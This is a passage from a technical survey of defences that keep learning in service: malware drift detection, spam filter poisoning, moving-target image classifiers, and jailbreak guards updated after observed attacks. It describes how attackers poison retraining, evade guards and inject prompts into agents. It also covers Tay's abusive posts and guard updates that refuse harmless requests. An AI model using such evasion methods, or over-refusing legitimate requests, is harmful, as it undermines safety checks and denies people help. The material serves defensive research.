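Chen and colleagues tried to solve this by measuring how closely a new app resembles apps that already have labels. Their system repeats four steps every month:

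1. The detector judges the new apps and gives each one an uncertainty score.
2. An analyst labels the most uncertain apps as harmless or malicious and names the malware family.
3. The developers add these apps to the training set and continue training the existing model.
4. The updated detector judges the next month's apps.

The uncertainty score depends on a neural network called an encoder, which turns each app into a point in space. Training penalises the encoder when the distance d between two apps is wrong. With m as a fixed margin, the penalties are:

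| Pair of apps | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | d | Pulls them as close together as possible |
| Both harmless, or malware from different families | max(0, d − m) | Keeps them within m of each other |
| One harmless, one malicious | max(0, 2m − d) | Pushes them at least 2m apart |

Earlier methods treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and harmless apps. Under the new scheme, the encoder is more likely to place an unseen family near other malware.

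To score a new app, the system treats its predicted label as correct and calculates the penalties between that app and its nearest labelled neighbours. Suppose m is 1 and an app predicted to be harmless is 0.4 away from each of two neighbours, one harmless and one malicious. The harmless neighbour adds no penalty, but the malicious one adds 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the app goes near the top of the analyst's list. If both neighbours were harmless, the penalty would be 0. The score also includes a term for the classifier's ordinary uncertainty.

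Chen and colleagues compared this system with a range of earlier methods. The strongest earlier method in most cases was a linear classifier that selected the apps with the least certain predictions for labelling. The table shows the share of malware that each missed, on apps from July 2013 to December 2018 and from July 2020 to December 2021.

| Labels a month | 2013–2018, linear classifier | 2013–2018, new system | 2020–2021, linear classifier | 2020–2021, new system |
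|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

Both kept the false positive rate below 1%. On the older apps, a detector without any retraining missed an average of 38% of malware, and retraining with even 50 labels a month, about 1% of the apps, improved considerably on that. With 200 labels a month, the new system would catch about 906 of the 1,000 malicious apps in a batch of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 43 of the 9,000 harmless ones.

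The results for 2020–2021 are less encouraging. The new system did much better than the linear classifier, but it still missed more than a quarter of malware with 200 labels a month and did no better than it had with 50.

An outbreak of ransomware called Mecor shows how much the choice of which apps to label can matter. In June 2014, both detectors missed every Mecor app, and the family made up 47% of the malware they missed. The new system selected some Mecor apps for labelling that month but improved only in July, when its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94. The linear classifier never selected one, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

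The results would probably be worse in service, because Chen and colleagues had no analyst and labelled the apps with hindsight. They used verdicts from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, as they stood long after the apps had appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that these verdicts take about a year to settle. An analyst would have to label each app within the month.

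The data contained malware from real attackers, some of whom had presumably changed their code to escape detection. But they were responding to the antivirus products of the time and had never encountered this detector. The study therefore tests how well the detector adapts as malware changes over time. This is a harder test than a fixed collection of attacks, but an easier one than facing an attacker who studies the system. Chen and colleagues excluded attacks designed to evade the detector.

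### Explaining what has changed

Chen and colleagues' system asks for a label without telling the analyst what is unusual about the app. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built an earlier system that does both. It also uses an encoder to place apps in a space where members of the same family are close together. For each family i, it finds the centre and the median distance of the family's members from it. It then compares the new app's distance from the centre, d_i, with that median:

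$$A = \min_i \frac{|d_i - \tilde{d}_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

Here d̃_i is the median distance and MAD_i measures how much members' distances vary. CADE flags the app as drifting if A is above 3.5. If a family's median distance is 2 and its MAD is 0.5, an app at a distance of 4.5 scores 5 for that family. The app counts as drifting only if it scores above 3.5 for every known family.

To explain the result, CADE looks for a small set of features that would bring the app close to the nearest known family if their values matched those of a typical member. In one example, the new app belonged to FakeDoc, a family that signs victims up to paid text-message services, and the nearest known family was GingerMaster. CADE selected 42 of more than a thousand features, and 27 of these were present in the app. Many concerned permission to read, write and send text messages, which matched published reports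 on how FakeDoc differs from GingerMaster.

Yang and colleagues checked the explanations by making the suggested changes. For FakeDoc, this cut the average distance to the nearest family by 98.8%, and 97.6% of the altered apps no longer counted as drifting. On records of network break-ins, the distance fell by 79.9%, but only 1.4% of the records stopped counting as drifting. The tests show that the features affected CADE's own measure of distance. They did not include analysts, so they did not measure whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

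To test detection, Yang and colleagues trained CADE on seven of eight malware families and checked whether it could find the eighth among new apps, repeating this for each family. Its average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for an earlier system called Transcend. These averages use the best score each system reached at any cutoff on its ranked list, and an analyst would not know exactly where that cutoff was. In a test on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, CADE was trained on 10 families and detected 153 of 160 new ones.

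The apps CADE selected also seemed very useful for retraining. A detector trained on older apps had an F1 of 0.70 on a newer collection. When Yang and colleagues retrained it with 100 additional labelled apps selected by CADE, its F1 rose to 0.91, compared with 0.71 for 100 apps selected by Transcend. But half the apps in this test were malware, and the researchers retrained the detector only once.

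Chen and colleagues later tried CADE in their monthly test, where 90% of apps were harmless. With 200 labels a month, the original design missed 21.7% of malware in the older data and 51.3% in the newer data, and did worse than the simple linear classifier on both. They found that CADE often placed new malware families near harmless apps. Improved versions of CADE still did worse than the new system, which gives no explanations. Explanations may help an analyst understand a new family, but in these tests choosing the right apps to label helped the detector more.

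### How attackers can teach a spam filter

Spam filters were an early example of a defence that keeps learning while in use. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) recalled that he and most of his colleagues had expected adaptive filters to end the cat-and-mouse game with spammers, but it continued. By 2008, researchers had also shown that spammers could exploit a filter's ability to adapt.

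SpamBayes, a popular free filter, learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Its basic spam score for a word w is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

where s is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 0 points to legitimate mail and a score near 1 to spam.

Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 10 of 1,000 spam messages (1%) and 200 of 1,000 legitimate ones (20%). Its score is

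$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.2} \approx 0.05$$

An attacker then sends 300 more spam messages containing "invoice". The user correctly marks them as spam and the filter retrains. The word is now in 310 of 1,300 spam messages (23.8%), so its score becomes

$$\frac{0.238}{0.238 + 0.2} \approx 0.54$$

SpamBayes ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so a word that used to count strongly in a message's favour no longer counts if an attacker moves its score into that range. If the attacker does this to many words, the filter starts to block legitimate mail.

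Common words take a lot of spam to shift, but rare ones do not. Take a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word that appears in 10 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages containing it, about 1% of the total, its score jumps from 0 to 0.91. A word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages would rise only to 0.09. (SpamBayes also moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, which should make little difference here.)

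Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on a collection of real email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). The attacker could not see the filter, its scores or the recipient's mail, and could not change any labels. In the broad version, each attack message contained a huge range of ordinary words. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter, SpamBayes, marked 36% of legitimate messages as spam or "unsure". At that point, most people would switch the filter off, and all the spammer's mail would get through.

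The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined. A limit on message length might stop this crude version, but Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows more about the victim's mail could use a shorter list of words.

They also tested a focused attack, in which the attacker wants to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and could guess 30% of the target message's words changed its classification 60% of the time. They used only 20 target messages, so the 60% figure is approximate.

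### Rejecting harmful training data

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which leaves a message out of the training data if adding it clearly makes the filter less accurate. For each new message, the system trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares their results on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples.

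RONI caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message caused the small filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while the worst ordinary spam message caused 4.4 more errors. The gap is fairly narrow for such a small test. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) wrote that he thought he was already doing something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

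The defence failed against the focused attack. A message that worsens the filter's classification of one future bid may have no effect on the 50 messages in the check. RONI also checks each message separately, so an attacker who knew about it might spread the damage over many messages that each do too little harm to be rejected, though Nelson and colleagues did not test this.

Another defence adjusted the filter's thresholds after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but with 1% attack mail it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users had to sort it themselves.

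Chen and colleagues warn of a further weakness in malware detectors that use active learning, which means they choose their own training data. An attacker could submit apps designed to make the detector uncertain, so that it selects them for labelling. In Chen and colleagues' older data, about 5,000 apps arrive each month. Twenty apps from an attacker would be 0.4% of these, but if the detector selected them all, they would take up 10% of a monthly budget of 200 labels. Even if the analyst labelled them all correctly, the detector might still learn to let other malware through. Severi and colleagues' attack on malware classifiers also used correctly labelled files, designed with the help of feature attributions. Chen and colleagues say that defending active learning against poisoning is an open problem.

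### The Tay chatbot

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. It took Tay offline within a day because the chatbot had posted racist and abusive messages. In its apology, Microsoft said some users had carried out a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked.

It is disputed how much Tay learned from its users, though people often describe it as a model that users poisoned. Some of its worst posts required no learning, because users could get Tay to repeat a message by asking. Tay also produced offensive replies without being asked to repeat anything, and Microsoft did not publish enough technical detail to show whether those came from the day's conversations or from Tay's original training data. The repair depends on the cause, because a developer can switch off a repeat function but has to find and remove the effects of bad training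 data.

### What safe retraining needs

Retraining needs labels from a source that the attacker does not control, and that source should not be the detector itself. Chen and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, a malware detector that reduced labelling work by training on its own predictions. Other researchers later found that its wrong predictions quickly corrupted its training. Reports from users are better evidence, though spammers can file them too. Even perfect labels would not have stopped Nelson and colleagues' attack, since all the attack messages really were spam.

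The team also needs to record where each training item came from and when it arrived. It can then limit how much any one sender or data feed contributes, and remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile. An attacker with many accounts can get round a per-account limit, so the team should also look for groups of new sources that send similar material.

Before each new version goes into service, the team should test it on data held out from training. The test items should be newer than the training data, or the results will overstate how well the filter performs, as Pendlebury and colleagues showed. Attackers should not be able to add items to the test set. These requirements conflict, because new data may be poisoned, while old data that the team has carefully checked does not represent current attacks. A reasonable compromise is to keep a checked older set and add a small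 sample of recent items that trusted staff have labelled.

Average accuracy on this test will not reveal every attack. A filter could pass easily while blocking all mail about one contract, so the test should include messages that the organisation must receive, and accuracy on them should be reported separately. Even then, the test would probably miss a backdoor like the ones Severi and colleagues planted.

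Finally, the team needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version. It should keep each version's training data as well as the model, because restoring an old model achieves little if the next round of training uses the same poisoned data. Recovery is harder with continual learning, because each model may inherit the effects of poisoned data that the team has since deleted. The team would have to go back to a model from before the attack and repeat the later training with clean data.

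Starting from scratch each month would avoid that inheritance, but it can make the detector less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' test on the older apps, a standard neural network with 200 labels a month missed 19.7% of malware when it started from scratch each time and 15.9% when it continued from the previous model. Rolling back to an earlier version also brings back its weaknesses. If their system had gone back from its July 2014 version to June's, it would have lost what it had just learned about Mecor.

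## Image classifiers that change between queries

Developers usually retrain malware and spam filters after new attacks appear. A moving-target defence changes the model without waiting for evidence of an attack. Attackers often need many queries to find a small change to an image that fools a classifier, but they can then keep using it. If the defender changes the model during the search, the altered image may no longer work.

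Defenders can do this in three ways:

- Keep a pool of models and use a randomly chosen one for each query.
- Keep a pool of models and replace the whole pool from time to time.
- Adjust the model, or the image, separately for every query.

An early example of random choice, *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018), drew ten neural networks from a larger pool. This stopped images that only just fooled the attacker's own networks, but it worked less well against images that fooled them by a wide margin. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) addresses attackers who obtain a deployed model and use it to design misleading roadside stickers. Its system makes new models whenever it is idle, so a stolen copy soon stops matching the models in use.

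### How Morphence works

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, describe a defence that replaces its pool after a set number of queries. They started with one accurate classifier, the base model, and made ten variants of it in three steps:

1. Add small random numbers to the base model's weights, different for each variant.
2. Retrain each variant on its own altered copy of the training images, for example with the images rotated or shifted. If its accuracy does not recover, start again with smaller random numbers.
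3. Give some of the variants adversarial training, which means training them on manipulated images with the correct labels.

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but less accurate on normal images. It lowered a single model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, from 83.6% to 75.4%. Amich and Eshete therefore trained some variants without it.

All ten variants classify each image, and Morphence returns the answer of the most confident one. Amich and Eshete expected the adversarially trained variants to be the most confident about manipulated images and the others about normal ones. The choice is not random, so an image always gets the same answer until the pool changes.

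Making a new pool takes time, so Morphence keeps some in reserve. Suppose there are K spare pools, each pool serves Q queries, each query takes T_q seconds, and making a new pool takes T_n seconds. The reserve lasts until the next pool is ready if

$$K \cdot Q \cdot T_q > T_n$$

With five spare pools, 0.1 seconds per query and ten hours to make a pool, Q has to be above 72,000. But at 72,000 the system would use up a pool every two hours and make one every ten, so the reserve would soon run out. To continue indefinitely while making one pool at a time, the system would need each pool to serve 360,000 queries, which may give an attacker plenty of time. In the experiments each pool served 1,000 queries, and Amich and Eshete had made all five pools in advance.

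### Results on digits and photographs

The table shows how often each system classified images correctly. Nine of Morphence's ten variants had adversarial training for CIFAR-10, and five did for MNIST (the handwritten digits).

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary model | MNIST, adversarially trained | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, ordinary model | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
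| None | 99.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| One-step attack, using the base model | 10.0% | 42.4% | 71.4% | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Smallest-change attack, using the base model | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| Repeated queries to the system itself | 29.0% | 59.4% | 97.8% | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| One-step attack, using a copy | 40.3% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
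| Smallest-change attack, using a copy | 97.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 51.4% | 54.7% | 55.0% |

Morphence beat the adversarially trained model in every row and lost little accuracy on normal images. But its most impressive figure, 97.8% against 0% for the smallest-change attack on MNIST, comes from a weak test. The attacker had full access to the base model, which never answers a query in Morphence, but not to the ten variants that do. This matters because images made with the smallest possible change tend to stop working on any model other than the one they were made for. In the last row, even the ordinary model, with no defence, got 97% right when the attacker designed the images on a copy of it.

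The repeated-query attack is a fairer test because the attacker queried Morphence itself. Against it, Morphence's gain over adversarial training was 38 percentage points on MNIST but less than four on CIFAR-10.

Amich and Eshete also measured how much replacing the pool helped by taking images that had fooled the first pool and testing them on the next four. On MNIST, 87% of the images stopped working. On CIFAR-10 only 21% did, so an attacker could have reused nearly four out of five.

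The variants were probably too similar because they all came from the same base model. Without adversarial training, an average of 86% of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled one variant in a one-step attack also fooled another. Giving every variant the same training images raised this to 95%, so using altered copies of the images helped, but not much.

### Attackers who expect the model to change

The follow-up paper, *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), tested the original Morphence against a stronger attack that changes the image in many small steps. Morphence classified about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as a model with no defence and slightly worse than a single adversarially trained model (14%). It sent almost all of the images to variants without adversarial training, because those were the most confident.

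The new version checks how unusual an image looks compared with the training data and sends unusual ones to the adversarially trained variants. This raised accuracy against the attack to 28%, or to 52% with a stricter threshold that cut accuracy on normal images from 83% to 79%. But the attacker still designed the attack images on the base model and did not try to make them pass the new check.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) reports an independent test of Morphence and three other moving-target defences, using malware detectors instead of image classifiers. The attacker saw only the verdicts and did not know that the target was changing, but allowed for the possibility by checking each altered program against several different stand-in models before sending it.

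On two collections of Android apps, up to 96% of the programs that passed this check also got past the defence. On a Windows collection, where the attacker could add features but not remove them, the maximum was 42%. Morphence let through an average of only about 1% on that collection across all the attacks that used stand-ins. Attackers who queried the target directly did better. They succeeded 72% and 90% of the time on the Android collections and 69% on Windows, averaged over all the defences in the study, including some that do not change.

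Rashid and Such sent each successful program 100 times. It evaded Morphence and two of the other defences every time. Against StratDef, which builds its pool from deliberately dissimilar models and varies which one it uses, successful programs worked again 95% of the time on one Android collection, 65% on the other and 53% on Windows. StratDef was also the hardest to evade overall with stand-in models, which suggests that the differences between the models matter more than how often the defender swaps them. The researchers altered lists of program features and did not build working malware, so a real attacker might find some of these changes harder to make.

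### Random answers and persistent attackers

Suppose an image fools two of the ten models in a pool, and the system picks one at random for each query. One attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If the defender had instead picked one of the ten models at random at the start and kept it, the attacker would still have a 20% chance of success, but trying again after a failure would not help, because every attempt would have the same result.

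Random choice therefore favours an attacker who needs only one success, such as someone trying to get a single malicious file into a company. It is worse for a spammer who wants to send a million copies of the same image, because a weakness in a fixed model would let them all through, while the random pool would stop about four in five. Random choice also helps an attacker less when each attempt takes a lot of work, such as putting up a new sticker on a road sign.

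An attacker can resubmit the same image until a random classifier gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. A classifier that gets an image right with probability p gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who simply resubmitted images, a version that used the same noise every time was more robust than one whose noise changed between queries, even with 100 copies per vote.

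They then checked whether randomness helped against attackers with full access to the model. It made almost no difference to randomised smoothing once each vote used about five copies, and a second defence performed nearly the same with and without it. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. It got 88% of manipulated images right with random noise but only 67% with the same noise every time, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that defences are about as robust without randomness. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns brought the figure back to 83%, and three patterns did as well as random noise. An attacker who resubmits an image to a system with three patterns can get at most three different results.

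There is also a case for keeping the randomness in smoothing, because random smoothing mathematically guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the answer. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee no longer holds if the noise is fixed and known to the attacker.

Randomness can also slow down an attacker who is still designing an image. Suppose one version of the image fools two models in ten and another fools three. An attacker who sent each version 100 times would pick the better one more than nine times in ten, but that single comparison would take 200 queries. In a simulation described in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), attackers who repeated their probes and threw out the inconsistent results raised their success rate by 16.7%.

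Randomness also makes the defence harder for honest testers to evaluate. Many attacks measure how the model responds to small changes in the image, and random answers make those measurements less reliable. If an attack fails for this reason, the tester may conclude that the defence is strong when its weak points are still there. Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers also release a version without randomness for testing.

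In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found that standard tests had made pools that use a random model for each query look much more robust than they were. Under an attack designed for them, the pools were easier to fool than a single model with ordinary adversarial training. Their follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), works out when a random pool can help and proposes a way to train one.

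### Defences that adjust to each input

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that do extra computation on every image. Some clean up the image before classifying it, and others adjust the model. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had full access to it. The table gives accuracy on manipulated CIFAR-10 images for six of the nine.

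| What the defence does | First reported | Retested | Same model without the defence | Increase in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the image towards the class the model already favours | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Lets the model's internal features settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Removes signs of manipulation found by a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
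| Tries to restore the image's natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Adds noise and then removes it | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176 times |
| Alters the image until the model treats two versions of it alike | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518 times |

All nine defences did worse than their developers had reported, and four made the model easier to fool than it was without them. Adding and removing noise helped a model that had no other protection, but that model still did much worse than good fixed models.

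The defence in the top row makes the model more confident in whatever answer it was going to give, so it almost never changes the answer. Attacks that rely on confidence scores stop working because the scores barely move, so a test that uses only those attacks can be misleading. When Croce and colleagues switched to an attack that uses only the final answer, the defence made no difference.

In other cases the mistake came from the testing software. A popular set of attacks returns the original image when it fails to fool the target model. Some developers ran these attacks on an ordinary robust model and then tried the resulting images on their defence, without realising that most of the images were unaltered.

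Croce and colleagues still think adjusting to each input is promising. They advise testers to begin with images that fool the underlying model and then design an attack for the particular defence.

### Detecting repeated queries

A defender can also look for the attacker's queries, because gradually refining an image involves sending many nearly identical versions. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for such sequences. The paper also introduced query blinding, a type of attack designed to get past these detectors.

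These detectors compare each new query with the most similar one in the history and raise an alarm if they are too close. Harmless users also send similar images, for instance from a security camera pointed at an empty car park. According to *AdvQDet* (2024), earlier detectors all made a poor trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch. Amich and Eshete chose not to refuse suspicious users because they expected to turn away too many legitimate ones.

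Detection would nevertheless deal with much of the nag factor. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

With p at 20%, as in the earlier example, this gives:

| Failed attempts noticed | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
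|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| All | 20% |

The two defences could therefore support each other. Random answers force attackers to send more queries, which gives the detector more evidence, and the detector limits how often they can try again. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that an attacker cannot return with a new account, so the defences would probably do worse in practice.

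Detection does little against attackers who prepare their attacks on a stand-in model. Rashid and Such could train useful stand-ins on the target's verdicts for 100 or fewer ordinary programs, and those queries would not have looked like variations of the same input.

### Language models

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so a jailbreak that fails once may work on a later attempt. Random choices in the Gemini cascade would have created the same weakness.

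*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) proposes changing the instructions around a language model but not the model itself. The system starts with an empty list of safety rules and adds to it as it encounters jailbreak attempts, so the same prompt may get a different answer later. Unlike Morphence, it changes only in response to attacks and keeps the resulting rules.

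In the paper's formal description of the problem, the attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the model's safety training but does not adapt the rewriting to the rules the system has collected so far. A harder test would let attackers see how the replies change and write prompts that the current rules do not cover. It should also let them submit fake jailbreaks, to see whether they can make the system adopt rules that block harmless requests.

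## Jailbreak guards updated from a few observed attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Adaptive attackers got past most of them in over 90% of attempts. Even if a persistent attacker can get past almost any fixed guard, the guard's developers can still try to stop the same attack from working again. Developers already update malware filters this way, but they may have hundreds of newly labelled examples a month, whereas the developers of a jailbreak guard may have to act on a single example.

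### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed judging a defence by how well it stops an attack after its developers have seen a few examples. They used six published jailbreak strategies and three target models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models from Meta and Mistral. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, screened the prompts sent to each model.

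For each strategy, the researchers prepared one set of attacks for the guard to learn from, a second to test the same strategy and a third to test an altered version of it. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between sets, so a guard could not do well by memorising the requests. They then compared five kinds of update:

- write rules that block prompts containing certain patterns of text
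- retrain the guard on the attacks and on harmless prompts
- train a simple classifier on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each prompt
- show the guard the five most similar known attacks whenever it judges a prompt
- add text to the end of every prompt to make known attacks fail.

Retraining the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones. The text-matching rules cut the success rate more than 15-fold for the same strategies, but they lost much more of their effect than retraining did when the strategy changed.

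The result for altered attacks is more useful because real attackers change their methods. But Peng and colleagues prepared the alterations in advance, so no attacker was responding to the updated guard. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the updates worked might design attacks to exploit the update process.

### Why generated variants help

A single jailbreak contains a general strategy and incidental detail, such as the subject of the request. A guard retrained on that one prompt may learn the detail instead of the strategy.

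Peng and colleagues had a language model summarise the strategy in the observed attack and write similar attacks for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 variants for each strategy. The subject changes across the variants while the strategy stays roughly the same, which should make the guard more likely to learn the strategy. Writing the summary resembles the explain step in the loop, though nobody checks whether the explanation is right.

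Without variants, attacks on the retrained guard succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over attacks that used the observed strategies and attacks that altered them. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The training set without variants repeated the original example until it was just as large, so the improvement came from variety, not from more training. The quality of the model that generated the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about 40%, and the trend was uneven.

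Variants helped the other methods less. They roughly halved the attack success rate for text-matching rules and for the embedding classifier, and made little difference to the method that adds text to prompts. Variants also cover only the strategy the defender has seen, so the guard may be no better prepared than before if an attacker switches to an unrelated one.

### The effect on harmless requests

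A guard can stop every jailbreak by refusing every prompt, so Peng and colleagues also measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. All five updates increased refusals, but retraining increased them only slightly.

This was partly by design, because the researchers adjusted the guard's threshold after retraining to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Attack success still fell sharply, so the guard had become better at separating attacks from harmless requests, not just stricter.

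The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts used for retraining also came from WildChat, and the researchers think some of the benefit came from training the guard on similar prompts. WildChat's creators had also filtered out inappropriate content, which probably removed many borderline requests. An overcautious update is more likely to block a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware than someone asking for a recipe.

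### The cost of a slow repair

Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the reply, even if it could not do so beforehand. This is plausible when a thorough check is too slow or expensive to run before every reply. A larger model or a person could read a sample of conversations later, and outside researchers might report jailbreaks for a reward. Successful attacks that nobody notices lead to no update.

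Once somebody has noticed an attack, speed matters a great deal. Suppose attackers make N attempts a day for T days, the defender installs a fix after t days, and the success rate is p₀ before the fix and p₁ after it. The number of successes is

$$N\,[\,p_0 t + p_1 (T - t)\,]$$

The table uses illustrative numbers: 200 attempts a day for 30 days, half of which succeed before the fix.

| When the fix arrives | Success rate after the fix | Successes in 30 days |
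|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 2% | 216 |
| After 1 day | 10% | 680 |
| After 10 days | 2% | 1,080 |
| After 10 days | 0% | 1,000 |
| Never | (no fix) | 3,000 |

Each day of delay adds 96 successful attacks if the fix brings the success rate down to 2%. A rough fix after one day, which still lets through 10% of attempts, does better than a perfect one after ten days.

The gap widens if attackers keep finding new methods. Suppose they find one every ten days that again works half the time. A team that fixes each one within a day would allow 408 successes in the month. A team that takes ten days would allow 3,000, the same as if it had done nothing, because each fix would arrive just as the attackers switched to a new method.

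Rapid response is much less useful if one successful attack can cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits misuse in which each failure does little damage or the attacker needs a long series of exchanges. A provider might tolerate 216 successful attacks if they produced rude replies, but not if they produced usable instructions for a weapon.

### Noticing new attacks

Three later systems try to automate noticing new attacks as well as repairing the guard. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer service chatbot. They based their guard on GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards, and trained it on about 19,000 short prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It looks for prompts unlike those in its training data, much as CADE looked for unfamiliar malware.

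The guard represents each prompt as a list of numbers, f(x), and measures how far that is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

$$d(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary, so that a difference counts for more in a direction where prompts are usually alike. The most accurate version of the guard flagged any prompt whose distance was greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

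In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten published kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the guard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, so it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At the same rates, if 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the guard would flag about 95 jailbreaks and roughly 35,000 ordinary prompts per million.

False alarms would be a serious problem because each flag triggers retraining, and the paper describes no step for checking whether the flagged prompt is an attack. In the experiments, every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak. In deployment, nearly all the flagged prompts might be harmless but unusual, such as a pasted error message or a question in another language. If the guard learned to treat these as attacks, it would start blocking the people who send them.

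An attack that looks ordinary would also escape notice. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which protects AI agents against prompt injection, instead looks for unusual behaviour in the agent's tool calls, file changes and network connections. If something looks wrong, another agent searches for the text that caused it. In principle, this could find an injection that reads like a normal web page. But in the main experiments, the researchers gave the system the attacks it had missed, so the results do not show whether it would have noticed them by itself.

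*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a judge. After each run, the judge read everything the agent was asked, did and received, and decided whether the agent had done anything harmful. It did not see the benchmarks' own labels, so its mistakes affect the published results. On one set of coding tasks, the judge read 1,424 runs and marked 96 as harmful, from which the system produced 23 policies.

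The judge was the same model as the agent, called separately. An attack that makes the agent treat a harmful action as acceptable might therefore work on the judge too. Le and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge could improve the system, but they did not test one.

### Updating weights, rules or policies

AdaptiveGuard updates its guard model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small number of weights and trains only those. For each of the ten kinds of jailbreak, Yang and colleagues held back 50 prompts for testing and used the rest for updates, one prompt at a time. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though the hardest kind of jailbreak took 38. Versions of Llama Guard updated in the same way took a median of four.

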